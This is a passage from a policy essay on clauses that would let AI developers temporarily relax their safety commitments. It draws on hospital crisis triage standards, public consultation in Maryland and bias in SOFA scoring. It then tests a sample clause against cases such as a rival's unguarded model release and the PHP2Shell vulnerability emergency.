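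Anthropic's recent pauses illustrate both kinds of ending. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company will review its training delay in January and may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Its pause on general releases has no end date and lasts until its misuse filters improve.

These pauses add protection, so a relaxation clause needs the opposite default. If Anthropic does nothing in January, the training delay presumably ends and the company goes ahead. When a company has lowered a safeguard, the safeguard should return if the company does nothing.

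But renewal can become a formality. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. To avoid this, a clause can require new evidence for each renewal and the same approvals as the original request. It can also limit the total length of the relaxation, after which the company must restore the safeguard or openly propose a permanent change to its policy.

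The first period should be long enough for someone outside the company to check what is happening. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so a 30-day limit would let a reviewer report at about the time of the first renewal vote. The company could also check every week whether the attacks are continuing and whether defenders are using the model, much as Massachusetts triage teams reassess intensive care patients at regular intervals. If not, it should restore the filter before the month ends.

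An expiry date does not limit a relaxation that nobody can reverse. If a company publishes a model's weights for 30 days, people who downloaded them will still have them on day 31. The people deciding on a request for such a relaxation should treat it as permanent, however short the stated period.

### What activation gives the company

When a state activates crisis standards, hospitals may get legal protection, exemptions from ordinary regulations or practical help. During COVID-19, they often got only some of these, or none. ASPR TRACIE counted twelve states that gave health workers specific legal relief, such as protection from lawsuits. Most states gave none, while many early declarations may have given more protection than conditions warranted.

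Some of the legal relief was also too narrow. It covered only decisions about treating COVID-19 patients, and ASPR TRACIE warns that this limit could make it harder to allocate resources fairly. A doctor might have been protected when giving a dialysis machine to a COVID-19 patient, but not when giving it to someone whose kidneys had failed for another reason. A law for AI developers would have a similar flaw if it protected companies that released a model early but not those that held one back, because it would encourage early releases.

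A relaxation clause allows an AI developer to depart from its own safety policy. In California, the clause probably also gives the developer some legal protection, because Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that lowers a safeguard under a clause in its framework can argue that it is still complying. A vague clause would therefore weaken both the law and the developer's commitment.

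Immunity from lawsuits would go much further. The case for it in medicine is that doctors have to treat somebody, gain nothing from rationing, and may avoid a fair procedure if it exposes them to lawsuits. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually keep its safeguard in place and may profit from lowering it.

Suppose a company would earn $40 million by removing a filter for a month, with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that expects to pay for all of it will keep the filter. A company with immunity from liability would gain $40 million by removing it, whatever the damage. But removing the filter would also be profitable for a liable company that could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, because its expected payment would be $20 million. Liability alone therefore can't fix the incentives, although immunity would make them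 worse.

Amodei similarly argues, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. In its policy proposals for Congress, Anthropic likewise says that federal law should not override people's claims under state law. These positions carry some weight because they would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits.

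A standard of reasonable care already gives an honest company some protection. A company that lowered a filter in a confirmed emergency, for a few verified users and with close monitoring, would have a good defence in court. Blanket immunity mainly helps companies that lack such a defence.

The best argument for some protection from liability is that courts judge with hindsight. A government might ask a developer to give defenders an unfiltered model during an attack, and the developer might refuse because it fears years of litigation if a defender misuses the model. A narrow law could cover only acts officials requested in writing, only until the activation ended, and only if the company had been careful. The government could compensate any victims, so that they wouldn't bear the losses from a decision made on the public's behalf. But a company should not be able to get this protection just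 by invoking its own clause.

### Duties to disclose changes and departures

Anthropic has to explain how any noteworthy deviation from its safeguards affected the overall risk, but generally not until its next Risk Report, up to six months later. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so if Anthropic lowers a safeguard just after that date, the public may not hear about it for almost seven months.

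Under its own rules, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It could adopt the same deadline for when it weakens a safeguard. When a staff complaint proves justified and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

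As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 sets some firmer deadlines. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

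New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators originally passed had penalties ten times as high, so a drafter should check the current text before relying on these figures.

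The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must send any update of its safety framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days and keep a changelog of what changed and why. The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework (quoted in a template by METR, 2025), which could make it hard to defend a long relaxation that left a company behind its peers. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's limit for a single violation.

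California's 30-day rule applies when a company changes its framework. It does not cover a company that stops applying a safeguard for three weeks but leaves the text unchanged, although that company may have broken its duty to comply with the framework. A relaxation clause should set its own deadline for such cases.

Immediate publication can be dangerous because attackers may learn which protection is down. A company could instead inform a regulator and an outside evaluator within a day and tell the public that it has activated the clause, but withhold the technical details until the safeguard is back. Anthropic already treats redactions in its Risk Reports this way, disclosing that each one exists and trying to give a brief reason.

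### The exception for safety work

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but a narrow exception lets safety and security staff use the model during the wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). This could be valuable, since Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding. Without the exception, such flaws could stay open for two weeks while the best tool for finding them went unused.

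The exception depends on how the company classifies its research. The commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), bars only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Much safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a team might use the new model to find tasks on which an AI cheats during training. Fixing those tasks makes the next model more honest, but probably also more capable. The wording appears to allow this research because the team's aim is safety.

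In a hypothetical company that devotes 20% of its AI-assisted research to safety and security, the wait covers the other 80%. If staff can describe half of that remaining work as improving reliability or security, the exception grows to 60% of all research and the wait covers only 40%. The 14-day wait would then hold back as much research as a pause on all research lasting less than 6 days, down from about 11.

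An exception can widen without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Parekh, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff from its capability teams to safety and security. That is good for safety, but if the company exempted work based on department, each transfer would widen the exception. Tools written during the wait can also spread, because a program that a safety team builds on day 3 may be useful to every researcher in the company on day 4.

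Amodei's proposal for legislation is worded slightly differently. As Lifland quotes it, a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during the wait. This could be read as a rule about effects as well as aims, which would be harder to evade. But a strict reading might also forbid the work on cheating.

One solution is to let safety teams use the new model freely but keep the code, data and findings it produces out of the training of more capable models until the wait ends. The company would list exempt projects in advance, and the outside evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could check a sample of them. The company could deploy a repair immediately if an evaluator confirmed that it was an urgent security fix.

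With a 14-day wait, this restriction would delay a useful safety improvement by two weeks at most. Amodei proposes that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. A delay that long would do much more harm and create much more pressure to stretch the exception. Anyone who lengthens a waiting period should therefore also tighten the definition of exempt work.

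A developer can also loosely interpret when the wait starts. Anthropic's commitment covers the 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models qualify. The wording doesn't mention versions saved partway through training, which may already be useful for research. In annawang's proposal, the wait applies separately to each saved version, and a developer that wrongly claims a model is exempt faces a penalty.

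### Ending a relaxation and reviewing it

Ending a relaxation should be easier than starting one. If the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a relaxation, either should be able to end it alone. The Covenant requires a government to inform other countries when it suspends rights and again on the date it ends the suspension. An AI developer could likewise announce when a relaxation starts and when it ends.

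Switching a filter back on may not restore the original protection. The model may have changed while the filter was off, users may have found new ways around it, and some people may still have special access. The company should test the filter again, cancel every exemption it granted and have an outside evaluator confirm the result. Until then, it should report the relaxation as still in force.

Hospitals' experience also shows why a company should plan its review before it relaxes a commitment. Massachusetts required a review each time crisis standards of care were activated, but many states had no formal activation to review. ASPR TRACIE had to assemble its national count afterwards and could not confirm whether two states had reached crisis conditions.

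An AI developer can avoid much of this by recording how often attacks succeed before it lowers a safeguard, then tracking who uses the model, what for, and whether the attacks decline. It should also record any misuse. Attacks might still decline for other reasons, so the developer should look for specific cases in which the model helped, such as a flaw that a defender used it to repair.

Anthropic already has a useful template for such a review. When it deploys certain models internally between Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. It could answer the same questions about every relaxation. Its yearly outside review would not be enough, because that review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good.

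Even a relaxation with an expiry date can become permanent. Customers build products that depend on the looser rule, and managers reassign the people who ran the old safeguard. After a few months, restoring the safeguard looks like a new cost. The company may then rewrite its policy to match what it already does. Idaho's temporary rule on crisis standards lasted months past its expected expiry, even though nobody was making money from it.

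A clause can bar the company from permanently weakening a safeguard while a relaxation is in force and for some months afterwards, unless an outside evaluator agrees that the old standard was wrong. Anthropic has a milder rule for the safety goals in its published roadmap. It says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. A relaxation clause would need firmer wording, because a company that has managed without a safeguard for months can easily argue that the safeguard was never necessary.

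## Winning agreement in advance from those who bear the risk

Even a strict relaxation clause lets a company put people at risk without their agreement. Hospital planners had to think about this problem early, since a patient can die because of a triage rule. Some planners asked the public what the rule should be before anyone needed it.

### Why planners wanted the public involved

*Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons for asking the public in advance how to allocate scarce resources such as ventilators. The public will live with the consequences. Doctors can estimate who is likely to survive, but medical knowledge can't settle whether a ventilator should go to the patient with the best chance, the youngest patient or whoever arrived first. Triage also needs people's cooperation,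 and they are more likely to give it if they saw how officials made the rules. These discussions need to happen beforehand because nobody has time for them during a crisis.

Opponents of public consultation argue that elected politicians already represent the public, that the subject may upset and confuse people, and that participants will feel cheated if they can't see what difference they made. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) report these objections in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* but still favour consultation. They knew of only 18 US consultations on pandemic policy, only a few of which dealt with intensive care.

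### The Maryland forums

The most thorough exercise took place in Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums with 324 participants. Eight were for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. The organisers kept the two groups apart so that the professionals wouldn't sway the public.

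Participants read about an imagined influenza pandemic, then talked in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They discussed who should get a ventilator when there were too few, and whether doctors should ever take one from a patient who needed it to survive and give it to another. They could question a panel of experts, whom the organisers had told to stick to facts. These were their views at the end of the day:

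| Principle for allocating ventilators | Would use it first | Would use it often or always | Would use it rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to live longest after recovery | 38% | 56% | 16% |
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 31% | 71% | 8% |
| Most valuable to others in the pandemic | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| First come, first served | 10% | 21% | 48% |
| Has lived through the fewest stages of life | 3% | 30% | 28% |
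| Lottery | 1% | 4% | 82% |

Most people wanted to combine several principles, but 55% of professionals would have looked first at how long patients might live after recovery, compared with 29% of the public. Black participants' odds of wanting to use that principle often or always were about a third of white participants' odds, while their odds of favouring first come, first served were more than twice as high. The survey didn't establish why. One plausible reason is that people with poorer access to medical care tend to have more chronic illness, so a rule that favours patients with more years left to live puts them at a disadvantage.

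Among professionals, 79% thought it was sometimes right to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, compared with 58% of the public. About half of those who answered both before and after the discussion changed their minds. Elson, Gwon and colleagues (2021) say in *Getting Real* that these participants came to see that reallocation would probably save more lives. But Biddison and colleagues report only how many people changed their minds, not in which direction, so the evidence for that interpretation is thin. Deliberation can also leave people less sure. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* describes Canadian town halls on the same subject, where one participant who started with clear views ended up "completely confused".

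The Maryland participants were volunteers who could spare half a day, and 63% of those from the general public had a college degree. Schoch-Spana and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 people in Central Texas in 2018. The Texans cared just as much about fairness but talked more about obligations to family, so planners can't assume that people in one state will accept what people in another do.

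### What Maryland did with the answers

The 2017 framework followed the forums only in part. It ranked patients mainly by their chance of surviving the illness and gave lower priority only to those likely to die within a year from another condition. More participants put a fuller count of future years first than any other principle, but the planners rejected it because it could penalise people already disadvantaged by poverty or racism. They also refused to give health workers priority. They used age to break ties and then allowed a lottery, which hardly anyone had wanted.

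These choices are defensible, since Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues had said from the start that public opinion alone can't determine what is right. But participants who saw the result might reasonably have asked what their half-day had achieved.

The state then did nothing with the framework. In March 2020 a group of large hospital systems turned it into a working plan. The group eventually included five systems, which together had about half the state's hospitals. According to Elson and colleagues, the governor put the plan on hold until it was needed, and the hospitals asked an ethics network not to share their draft in case competing versions spread. As a result, most of the public couldn't read a plan that had grown out of open forums. At one small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy had to search for guidance on what to do if supplies ran out.

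Nine Maryland hospitals were operating under crisis standards during the winter surge of 2021–22, Baltimore Fishbowl reported in *Hogan declares 30 day state of emergency for Maryland*. The hospital systems did not agree on a common framework with disability and ageing groups until May 2022.

### Complaints about plans written by experts

Most states consulted far less than Maryland. For *Behind the Scenes*, Riggan, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 36 people from 34 states about how their plans were developed. Most writing groups consisted mainly of clinicians, and many groups had only days or weeks to finish. One interviewee thought it was sometimes better to ask for forgiveness than permission. Another recalled that perhaps two of a committee's 25 members were not white.

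Disability groups read the plans and objected. Alabama's 2010 plan denied ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" and to those with moderate to severe dementia. After a complaint, the civil rights office of the US health department announced on 8 April 2020 that the state had withdrawn those rules. The office also warned against strict age limits that ruled people out without an individual assessment. Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Utah and Arizona changed their plans after similar complaints.

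In a July 2020 bulletin, the office added that hospitals must not turn people away from intensive care because of race, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021). Riggan and colleagues found that 13 of the 34 states they studied kept revising their plans during the pandemic, in response to complaints of bias or to changing needs.

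Massachusetts revised its plan twice in 2020. Medical experts and ethicists had written the first version, and advocates for disabled people, older adults and communities of colour criticised it. For the second revision, the state's Department of Public Health enlarged the working group, which then included the head of a disability organisation and the chair of the governor's Black advisory commission. The department gave the public six days to comment on the draft.

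Maryland's agreement shows what such groups can win. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022) drops age as a tie-breaker and marks patients down only if they will probably die before leaving hospital. It also corrects the scoring for existing disabilities, so a patient with quadriplegia gets the best possible score for movement, because paralysis that predates the illness is a poor predictor of whether the patient will survive it.

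In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule on disability discrimination that applies to hospitals receiving federal money. They may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because they think a patient will burden others, or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. They may still refuse treatment that the best available evidence shows is not clinically appropriate. The department's explanation of the rule discusses crisis standards of care as one place where such discrimination occurs. A state that writes a triage plan therefore has to include these protections among the minimum protections the plan must keep.

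### A precise score that misjudged patients

The objections to SOFA, the organ failure score, were more technical. ASPR TRACIE found that most state plans relied on it heavily. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse failure. COVID-19 could destroy a patient's lungs but leave the other organs working, and such a patient might score only 4 out of 24. Maryland's 2017 framework put everyone with 8 or less in the best category, so patients with very different chances of survival could end up in the same group. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* advises against giving SOFA much weight in any disease that mainly affects the lungs.

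Many guidelines treated a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died. A hospital that refused treatment to these patients would have turned away two likely survivors for every patient who was going to die anyway. Age alone predicted death better than SOFA, both among all the patients and among the 642 in intensive care. SOFA did better than age in a comparison group of intensive care patients from another database, so its weakness may have been specific to COVID-19.

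The civil rights office let hospitals consider age instead, but only if they had no better way to assess the risk of death and age was clearly linked to death from the disease in question.

SOFA also overstated the risk of death for Black patients. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. A triage team that used the score would therefore have given Black patients lower priority than they should have had. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a larger study, of 166,751 patients before the pandemic, in which SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

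A small scoring error can decide who gets a ventilator. Suppose two patients have the same chance of survival but have SOFA scores of 11 and 12. Maryland's framework gives the first patient two points and the second three, so the first gets the ventilator.

Studies of COVID-19 patients are less consistent. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 patients in a Connecticut hospital system, Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or above. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients but no significant difference in hospital deaths, which is consistent with the score exaggerating their risk. But Gershengorn and colleagues found no significant link between race and priority scores among more than 1,100 patients at two Miami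 hospitals, according to a summary by the Indiana Clinical and Translational Sciences Institute. That doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because the Miami study looked at whether scores differed by race, not whether equal scores meant equal risk.

### Whether a written rule is easier to correct

In the Maryland forums, one participant said it was "much easier to work with hard numbers" than to make value judgements on the ground. SOFA's hard numbers probably helped it spread from plan to plan. A frontier safety policy could have the same problem if its trigger is a test score that developers chose for earlier models, because the score would look objective even after it had stopped measuring the danger.

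Rationing by unwritten rules was often worse in 2020. Early reports suggested that older people with COVID-19 almost always died, and some doctors decided on their own not to offer them ventilators. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* points out that these decisions may have raised the death rate among older patients, which would have made the early reports look more accurate than they were. One clinician was rationing ventilators without knowing that the state had just delivered several more, and found out only just in time. Disability groups could not challenge rules like these because nobody had written them down.

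By contrast, anyone could read Alabama's plan, and the state withdrew the offending rules soon after advocates complained. But publication alone isn't enough, since those rules had stood for ten years. Researchers had also published warnings about SOFA before the pandemic. In 2020, according to Bioethics Today's *Standard Racism*, a federal preparedness office called using SOFA in treatment decisions "not ethically justified", yet many plans kept it. Errors last until someone examines the rule and those responsible have to respond. Even simple errors can get published. Maryland's 2017 framework gives the highest possible score as 5, although its points add up to 7. The 2022 version gives the correct total.

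This is a good reason for an AI developer to publish a relaxation clause and the evidence behind its triggers well before an emergency. The developer should also say who can challenge a trigger and how soon it must reply to them.

### Who could agree to a weaker AI safeguard

People can agree to a triage rule in advance because any of them might benefit from it. Suppose 100 patients need ventilators and only 50 are available. Half the patients have a 70% chance of surviving on a ventilator, the other half have a 30% chance, and nobody survives without one. A lottery would save about 25 people, while choosing by prognosis would save about 35. Someone who doesn't know which half they will be in should prefer choosing by prognosis, since it raises their chance of survival from 25% to 35%.

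Someone who already has a serious illness may know that their prognosis will put them in the lower half. Choosing by prognosis then cuts their chance of survival from 15% to zero. A majority vote wouldn't make that fair, which is why disabled people needed legal protection as well as a place at the meeting.

A similar test works for AI. During a cyberattack on hospitals and power companies, an AI company might give verified defenders an unfiltered model. The people exposed to possible misuse also depend on those services, so they might well accept the added risk. If the company lowers the same safeguard to keep up with a rival, it gets most of the benefit and the public bears most of the danger, so few people outside the company would have a reason to agree beforehand.

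Who is at risk also depends on the safeguard. A weaker filter against hacking mostly endangers organisations with poor security and the people who rely on them, whereas a weaker filter against biological weapons endangers everyone.

### Whom AI developers have consulted

So far, developers seem to have consulted mainly their own staff, outside experts and sometimes governments. Apparently none has asked the public when it may lower a safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. That exercise was about how the chatbot should behave, but it shows that a company can organise a public consultation. California's legislators represent some of the people at risk, but their law lets companies choose their own thresholds.

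Outside reviewers can check a company's evidence, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Employees can notice that a safeguard has quietly weakened, but they are also a poor substitute for the public. Health workers in Maryland had no product to sell, yet they were much more willing than other people to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another. AI employees may also own shares in the company whose risks they are judging. Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust brings in people from outside management, though nobody exposed to the risk elected them.

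Public comment would let outsiders find flaws that the drafters missed. It works best for people who already have an organisation with lawyers and time, as disabled people did in 2020. The future victims of an AI-assisted epidemic have no such organisation. A developer could ask public health bodies, hospitals and consumer groups to comment on the victims' behalf, and give them much more than six days to do so.

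Forums like Maryland's are well suited to questions about values. An organiser could describe a wave of attacks on hospitals and ask whether a company should ever lift its hacking filter for defenders, how much added risk would be acceptable, and whom the company should tell. Participants could answer without knowing how to test a model, but they would need an honest account of what the experts don't know, which is harder to provide for AI than for ventilators.

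### Slow consultation and missing consent

Maryland took five years to get from its first forum to a finished framework. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, so a forum's findings on the details of one version could be out of date before they were published. Findings about values should stay current for longer, because people's views on whether a company may endanger strangers to protect its market share probably change more slowly than the models do.

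Faster methods exist too. Colorado was holding weekly meetings with community leaders by the end of March 2020. A health official told the National Academies' workshop that the pace had ruled out some of the best ways to involve people, but that the relationships proved useful again when vaccines arrived. Riggan and colleagues recommend that states consider a standing committee with varied members, which can regularly review a plan and is already in place when an emergency starts. AI developers could set up a joint committee so that the same people don't have to study a dozen policies separately.

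The objection that a company cannot obtain the public's consent is harder to answer. People who consent to something must be able to refuse it, and nobody can opt out of an epidemic. The company would also choose whom to invite and what to ask, and it could use a favorable result to justify a decision it had already made. A government has a better claim to act for the public, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil.

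A developer should therefore treat the forums' results as evidence of what people would accept, not as permission. An independent body should run the forums and publish the results, and the developer should publicly explain why it rejects any recommendation. The developer should also put the exceptions where participants will see them, since many people who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause had not understood that it was conditional.

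## A sample clause tested on four cases

Drafters can find many faults in a relaxation clause before publishing it by testing it on imaginary requests. The clause below is an illustration, and no developer has adopted it. It assumes a company with a board, independent trustees like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and an outside evaluator whom the trustees choose.

### The clause

| Part | Text | Reason |
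|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | The company may lower a safeguard only if an event it did not deliberately cause is killing or injuring people or disabling essential services, or specific evidence shows that it soon will, and lowering that safeguard would directly reduce the harm. | A danger that the relaxation can't reduce is no reason to lower protection. |
| 2. Exclusions | Lost revenue, market share or technical lead never counts, nor does a rival's progress or weaker safeguards. The company must first try measures that give up less protection, and must give away any revenue the relaxation earns. | Competitive pressure is constant, so a clause that accepted it would apply almost all the time. |
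| 3. Decider | The chief executive makes the request. The trustees' evaluator, or a civilian agency that will not use the model, confirms the facts. The board and the trustees must both approve. All answer within 48 hours, with reasons. If waiting would endanger lives, the chief executive may act alone for 24 hours. | The people who would gain from a relaxation often know the facts best but shouldn't be the judges of them. |
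| 4. Floor | Nobody may relax the protection of model weights, public filters against biological and chemical weapons, logs, incident reports or staff complaint channels. | No plausible emergency requires lowering these, and much of the damage would be permanent. |
| 5. Substitute protections | The approval lists the model, users and task. The company logs all use, and people review the logs daily. | A few known users under close watch add much less risk than every customer would. |
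| 6. Expiry | The safeguard returns within 30 days, or earlier if the board or the trustees decide. Each renewal needs new evidence and the same approvals. The total may not exceed 90 days. | A company that profits from a relaxation has little reason to notice that the emergency is over. |
| 7. Disclosure | The company tells its regulator and the evaluator within 24 hours and the public within 72. It may withhold details only while the evaluator agrees that they would help attackers. | Outsiders can't object to a change they don't know about. |
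| 8. Review | Within 30 days of the end, the evaluator publishes the benefits and harms. The company may not permanently weaken the safeguard for six months afterwards. | Without a review, a temporary exception can become the new standard. |

Each case compares this clause with a policy that has no exception and with one that has a loose competitor clause. The loose clause, much like Anthropic's 2025 footnote, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has, or will soon have, a comparable model without equivalent safeguards. The company and its figures are invented, but the software emergency in the second case is real.

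### A rival releases an unguarded model

On 1 March 2027 a rival releases a model about as capable as the company's, with no filter against hacking. The company earns $10 billion a year and expects to lose $2 billion of that. On 3 March its chief executive asks to remove the company's hacking filter for all customers.

The request fails at part 1, because the rival's model has not yet hurt anyone and removing a second filter would not make that model safer. Part 2 also rules out the request, because neither lost revenue nor a rival's weaker safeguards can count as a reason. Under part 3, the evaluator has until 5 March to reply but should need little of that time. The filter stays on, and parts 4 to 8 do not apply.

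Suppose that on 20 March criminals use the rival's model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The chief executive can now point to real harm, and security teams restoring the hospitals' systems might qualify for unfiltered access. But the approval would cover only those teams and that task, so the company couldn't use the attack to win back its other customers. It would also have to give away the revenue from this access.

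If the commitment had no exception, the company would also have kept its filter in place on 3 March, but it would later have had to turn away the hospitals' security teams. The loose competitor clause would have allowed the company to remove the filter for everyone that day, with no date for restoring it. If it had, the criminals would have had access to two unguarded models.

The sample clause can't stop a board that faces a $2 billion loss from rewriting the whole policy, because part 8 prevents this only after a relaxation. In California, the company would at least have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

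### Attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker without a password run commands on almost any server running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

The maintainers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. Their security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and fixing them became urgent. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two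 months of joint work that followed. Everyone involved was supposed to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready.

On 19 October rumours began to spread on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Early on 21 October Chainguard, a company that had received the fixes in advance, published them before the official release, so attackers could study them while most PHP users were still waiting. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified publishing early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. But some attackers did have a head start, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official fixes (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

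PHP's maintainers brought their announcement forward by a day and released the fixes on 21 October. British and European cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the secrecy had largely held and that the mass break-ins many people expected did not happen at first.

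A week later, hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and reach a network linked to the US government (Corvin, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, 2026). On 30 October, International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026) reported a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers were using both flaws. By 19 November, the maintainers had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one caused by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

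Suppose the imaginary company had already adopted the sample clause. On 19 October, 60 security teams from web hosts and hospitals ask it to exempt them from its hacking filter for ten days so they can test and repair their PHP systems.

Part 1 requires specific evidence of imminent harm. Calif's working attack qualifies, and Amazon's record would too if Amazon shared it, but rumours would not. The PHP maintainers examined several supposed attack programs circulating on 20 October and found none that worked.

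It is harder to show that lifting the filter would help. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. But Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's programme gave projects like PHP access to its restricted cyber models. Defenders may not need restricted abilities to find a flaw, but they may need them to test a repair, because that means attacking it.

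Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluation, its restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests and the standard model completed 1.5%. Those figures don't measure how well either model repairs PHP, so the evaluator tests the imaginary company's model on 20 repair tasks. If the model completes 6 with the filter on and 17 with it off, the request passes part 1.

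Part 2 requires the company to look for a lesser measure, and one already exists. OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves vetted defenders and has had two levels of access since August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidising access. The company refers all 60 teams to Daybreak. If Daybreak can admit 45 of them in time, only 15 still need the company's model, and they get it free.

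Under part 3, the evaluator confirms the facts, and the board and the trustees approve the request by 21 October. The PHP episode supports having both a deadline and an independent decider, because the maintainers' security team had no deadline and stalled, and Chainguard decided for itself that the emergency justified an exception. OpenAI has since published a plan for AI-found flaws under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

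Part 4 doesn't rule this out, because the hacking filter isn't part of the floor. Under part 5, the company lists the 15 teams, limits them to PHP repairs and has people read the logs every day. It could also have security engineers review findings before passing them to maintainers, as OpenAI's partners do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such a model would add some protection, but this one came out only on 5 November.

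Under part 6 the access ends on 31 October, which turns out to be too soon. CISA's warning on 30 October counts as new evidence, so the board and the trustees renew the access until 30 November, and it is still in place when the incomplete repair is discovered. Access that lasted until the danger had passed might never end, because Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not get a fix. Under the 90-day limit, access could not continue beyond 19 January 2027.

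Part 7 requires a public announcement by 24 October, when the fixes are already out. If the teams had asked on 11 August, an announcement that mentioned PHP would have alerted attackers about ten weeks before the fixes. So the company would have announced only that it had lifted its hacking filter for some defenders, and would have kept the name of the software secret for as long as the evaluator agreed.

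The evaluator's review under part 8 is due by 30 December. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode was a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins fits either answer, because the precautions may have prevented them. The evaluator should therefore count the flaws that the 15 teams used the model to repair, along with any misuse.

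If the commitment had allowed no exception, those teams would have had only the filtered model, which completed 6 of the 20 tasks. The loose competitor clause wouldn't have helped them, because the emergency did not involve a reckless rival. The company could have stretched that clause by pointing to a competitor's less restricted cyber model, but it might then have lifted the filter for all its customers, including attackers.

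### A government wants the model before the tests are finished

On 3 May 2027 a defence ministry demands the company's newest model by 7 May and cites national security. The company's safety tests will not finish until 24 May.

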